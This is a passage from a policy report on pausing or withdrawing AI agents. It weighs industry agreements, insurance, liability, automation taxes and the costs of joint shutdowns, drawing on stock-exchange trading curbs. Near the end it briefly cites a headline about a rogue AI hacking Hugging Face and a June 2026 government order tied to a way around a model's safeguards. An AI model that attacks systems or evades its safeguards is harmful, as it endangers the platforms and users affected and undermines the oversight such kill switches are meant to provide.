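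Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, initially signed the Paris Call. The Dutch government's list now has nine countries, including Britain and Japan, but only nine companies. The agreement remains open to new signatories, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026). The French safety group CeSIA complained that the agreement lacked enforcement power, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The United States, China, Google and Meta were on neither list, so even if signatories had made a binding promise to stop together, companies could still have moved their agents to Google's models.

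The signatories did support classifying incidents in the same way and sharing alerts about serious ones. If they succeed, companies could eventually have a common trigger for pausing AI agents, which they now lack. An exchange can halt trading for everyone at a 7 percent fall only because everyone measures the fall in the same way.

### Making agents more expensive to run

Some measures could make companies withdraw agents without an agreement between them, and so without permission from a competition authority. In the first table of this report, deploying an agent adds 2 to a firm's yearly profit whatever its rival does. If a measure raises the yearly cost of running the agent by more than 2, each firm earns more by withdrawing it, even if its rival keeps its own.

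Customers can impose such a cost, as Kemper did in 1989 when it boycotted brokers over program trading. Kemper could identify the brokers that did the most program trading because the exchange published rankings. Most customers of a bank or an airline have no comparable list for AI agents. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to tell when they are talking to an AI system, but it does not cover an agent that only decides their refund without talking to them.

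Insurers can ask companies better questions about their agents than customers can. Suppose an agent saves a retailer $2 million a year, but its insurer charges an extra $3 million a year to cover the agent's mistakes. The retailer would have a financial reason to withdraw the agent, and so would a rival with the same insurer and the same savings. But the rival may find an insurer that charges less, or go without cover. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. An exclusion puts pressure on a company only if the company is worried about bearing the losses itself.

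Those losses depend on the courts. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its website chatbot's wrong advice about a discount for bereaved travelers, although the airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. An award of about 800 Canadian dollars would not persuade any airline to give up automation, but thousands of similar claims might. New EU rules that apply from December 9, 2026 make it easier for people to claim compensation when defective software injures them or damages their property, but they do not cover most mistakes a customer-service agent could make, such as refusing a valid refund. Breeden listed who pays for an agent's mistaken purchases among the biggest unsettled issues.

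Liability has a clear advantage over a kill switch in that it falls hardest on companies whose agents do harm, so companies with safe agents can keep using them. But it works slowly and depends on someone noticing the harm, proving it and finding a company that can pay. A firm could also limit its liability by putting its agents in a subsidiary with few assets or using contracts to shift the risk to customers.

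A tax on automation would apply to safe and unsafe agents alike. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favor one, to make each company pay for the sales that its layoffs cost the others. In the five-firm example given earlier, that loss is 28 percent of the worker's wage for each automated task. A tax of that amount would cut automation from 63 percent of tasks to 35 percent, the level that is best for the firms jointly. A government would collect it continuously, with no trigger, so the result would be a lasting partial withdrawal.

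Choosing the tax rate would be difficult. If workers spent 1 percent of their income on their own industry's products, instead of half, the right tax would fall to about half a percent of the wage, which would hardly be worth collecting. Tax officials would also have to decide what counts as an automated task. A retailer that replaces ten clerks with an agent is an easy case, but a new company that uses an agent and never hired clerks is harder to classify. Companies could also buy the same service from a country without the tax, and their foreign rivals would not pay it.

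Governments have shown little interest in the idea. The European Parliament rejected a robot tax in 2017. The same year, South Korea only reduced a tax break for companies that invested in automation, though this is often called the first robot tax. If the choices are strategic complements, Banerjee and Wang's result suggests that a temporary measure could be enough, and that may be easier to pass than a permanent tax.

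### What joint stops could damage

Stopping an agent suddenly can hurt the people it serves. Commonwealth Bank's new platform handles about 65,000 conversations a day, and the bank could not find enough staff overnight to take them all. Senator Paul objected to Kennedy's bill partly because doctors and others might have to build kill switches into everyday tools. A sudden stop may also leave a task half finished, as when a trading firm's kill switch blocks the second half of its trade.

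The House bill would require officials to weigh the risk to critical infrastructure, but a company also needs a backup. In her speech, Breeden asked whether important financial firms should keep completely separate backup systems, and whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions in an emergency. A similar duty for AI agents could require companies to keep enough trained people to do the most important work without the agents. This would be expensive, but all competitors would have to pay for it. It would also stop companies from losing the skills they would need to withdraw an agent.

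Someone also has to control the switch, and under the House bill that would be the administration of the day, as The Next Web pointed out in *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch*. Anthropic said the June 2026 order gave no specific details of the government's concern. The company believed it involved a way around Fable's safeguards that had exposed only minor security flaws. The government may have known more than it told Anthropic. But an official who can turn off a model that thousands of companies depend on can also use that threat to get other things from its supplier. The bill would let a company challenge an order in court, but its model could stay off for weeks while judges considered the case.

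Limits that apply to everyone can also protect established companies. If Nasdaq's dealers had been able to ban trading programs in 1996, they could have kept Island out and continued charging wide spreads. A bank with thousands of call-center staff might likewise welcome a ban on AI agents, because a new competitor could not afford to hire as many people. The House bill spares smaller AI suppliers the cost of complying by covering only those with $500 million in revenue, but this also leaves out the agents used by the smaller suppliers' customers.

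An expiry date would give officials a reason to check whether a limit still helped. The stricter Rule 80A began as a one-year trial, but the limits lasted seventeen years, and the exchange finally concluded that they had not affected volatility.
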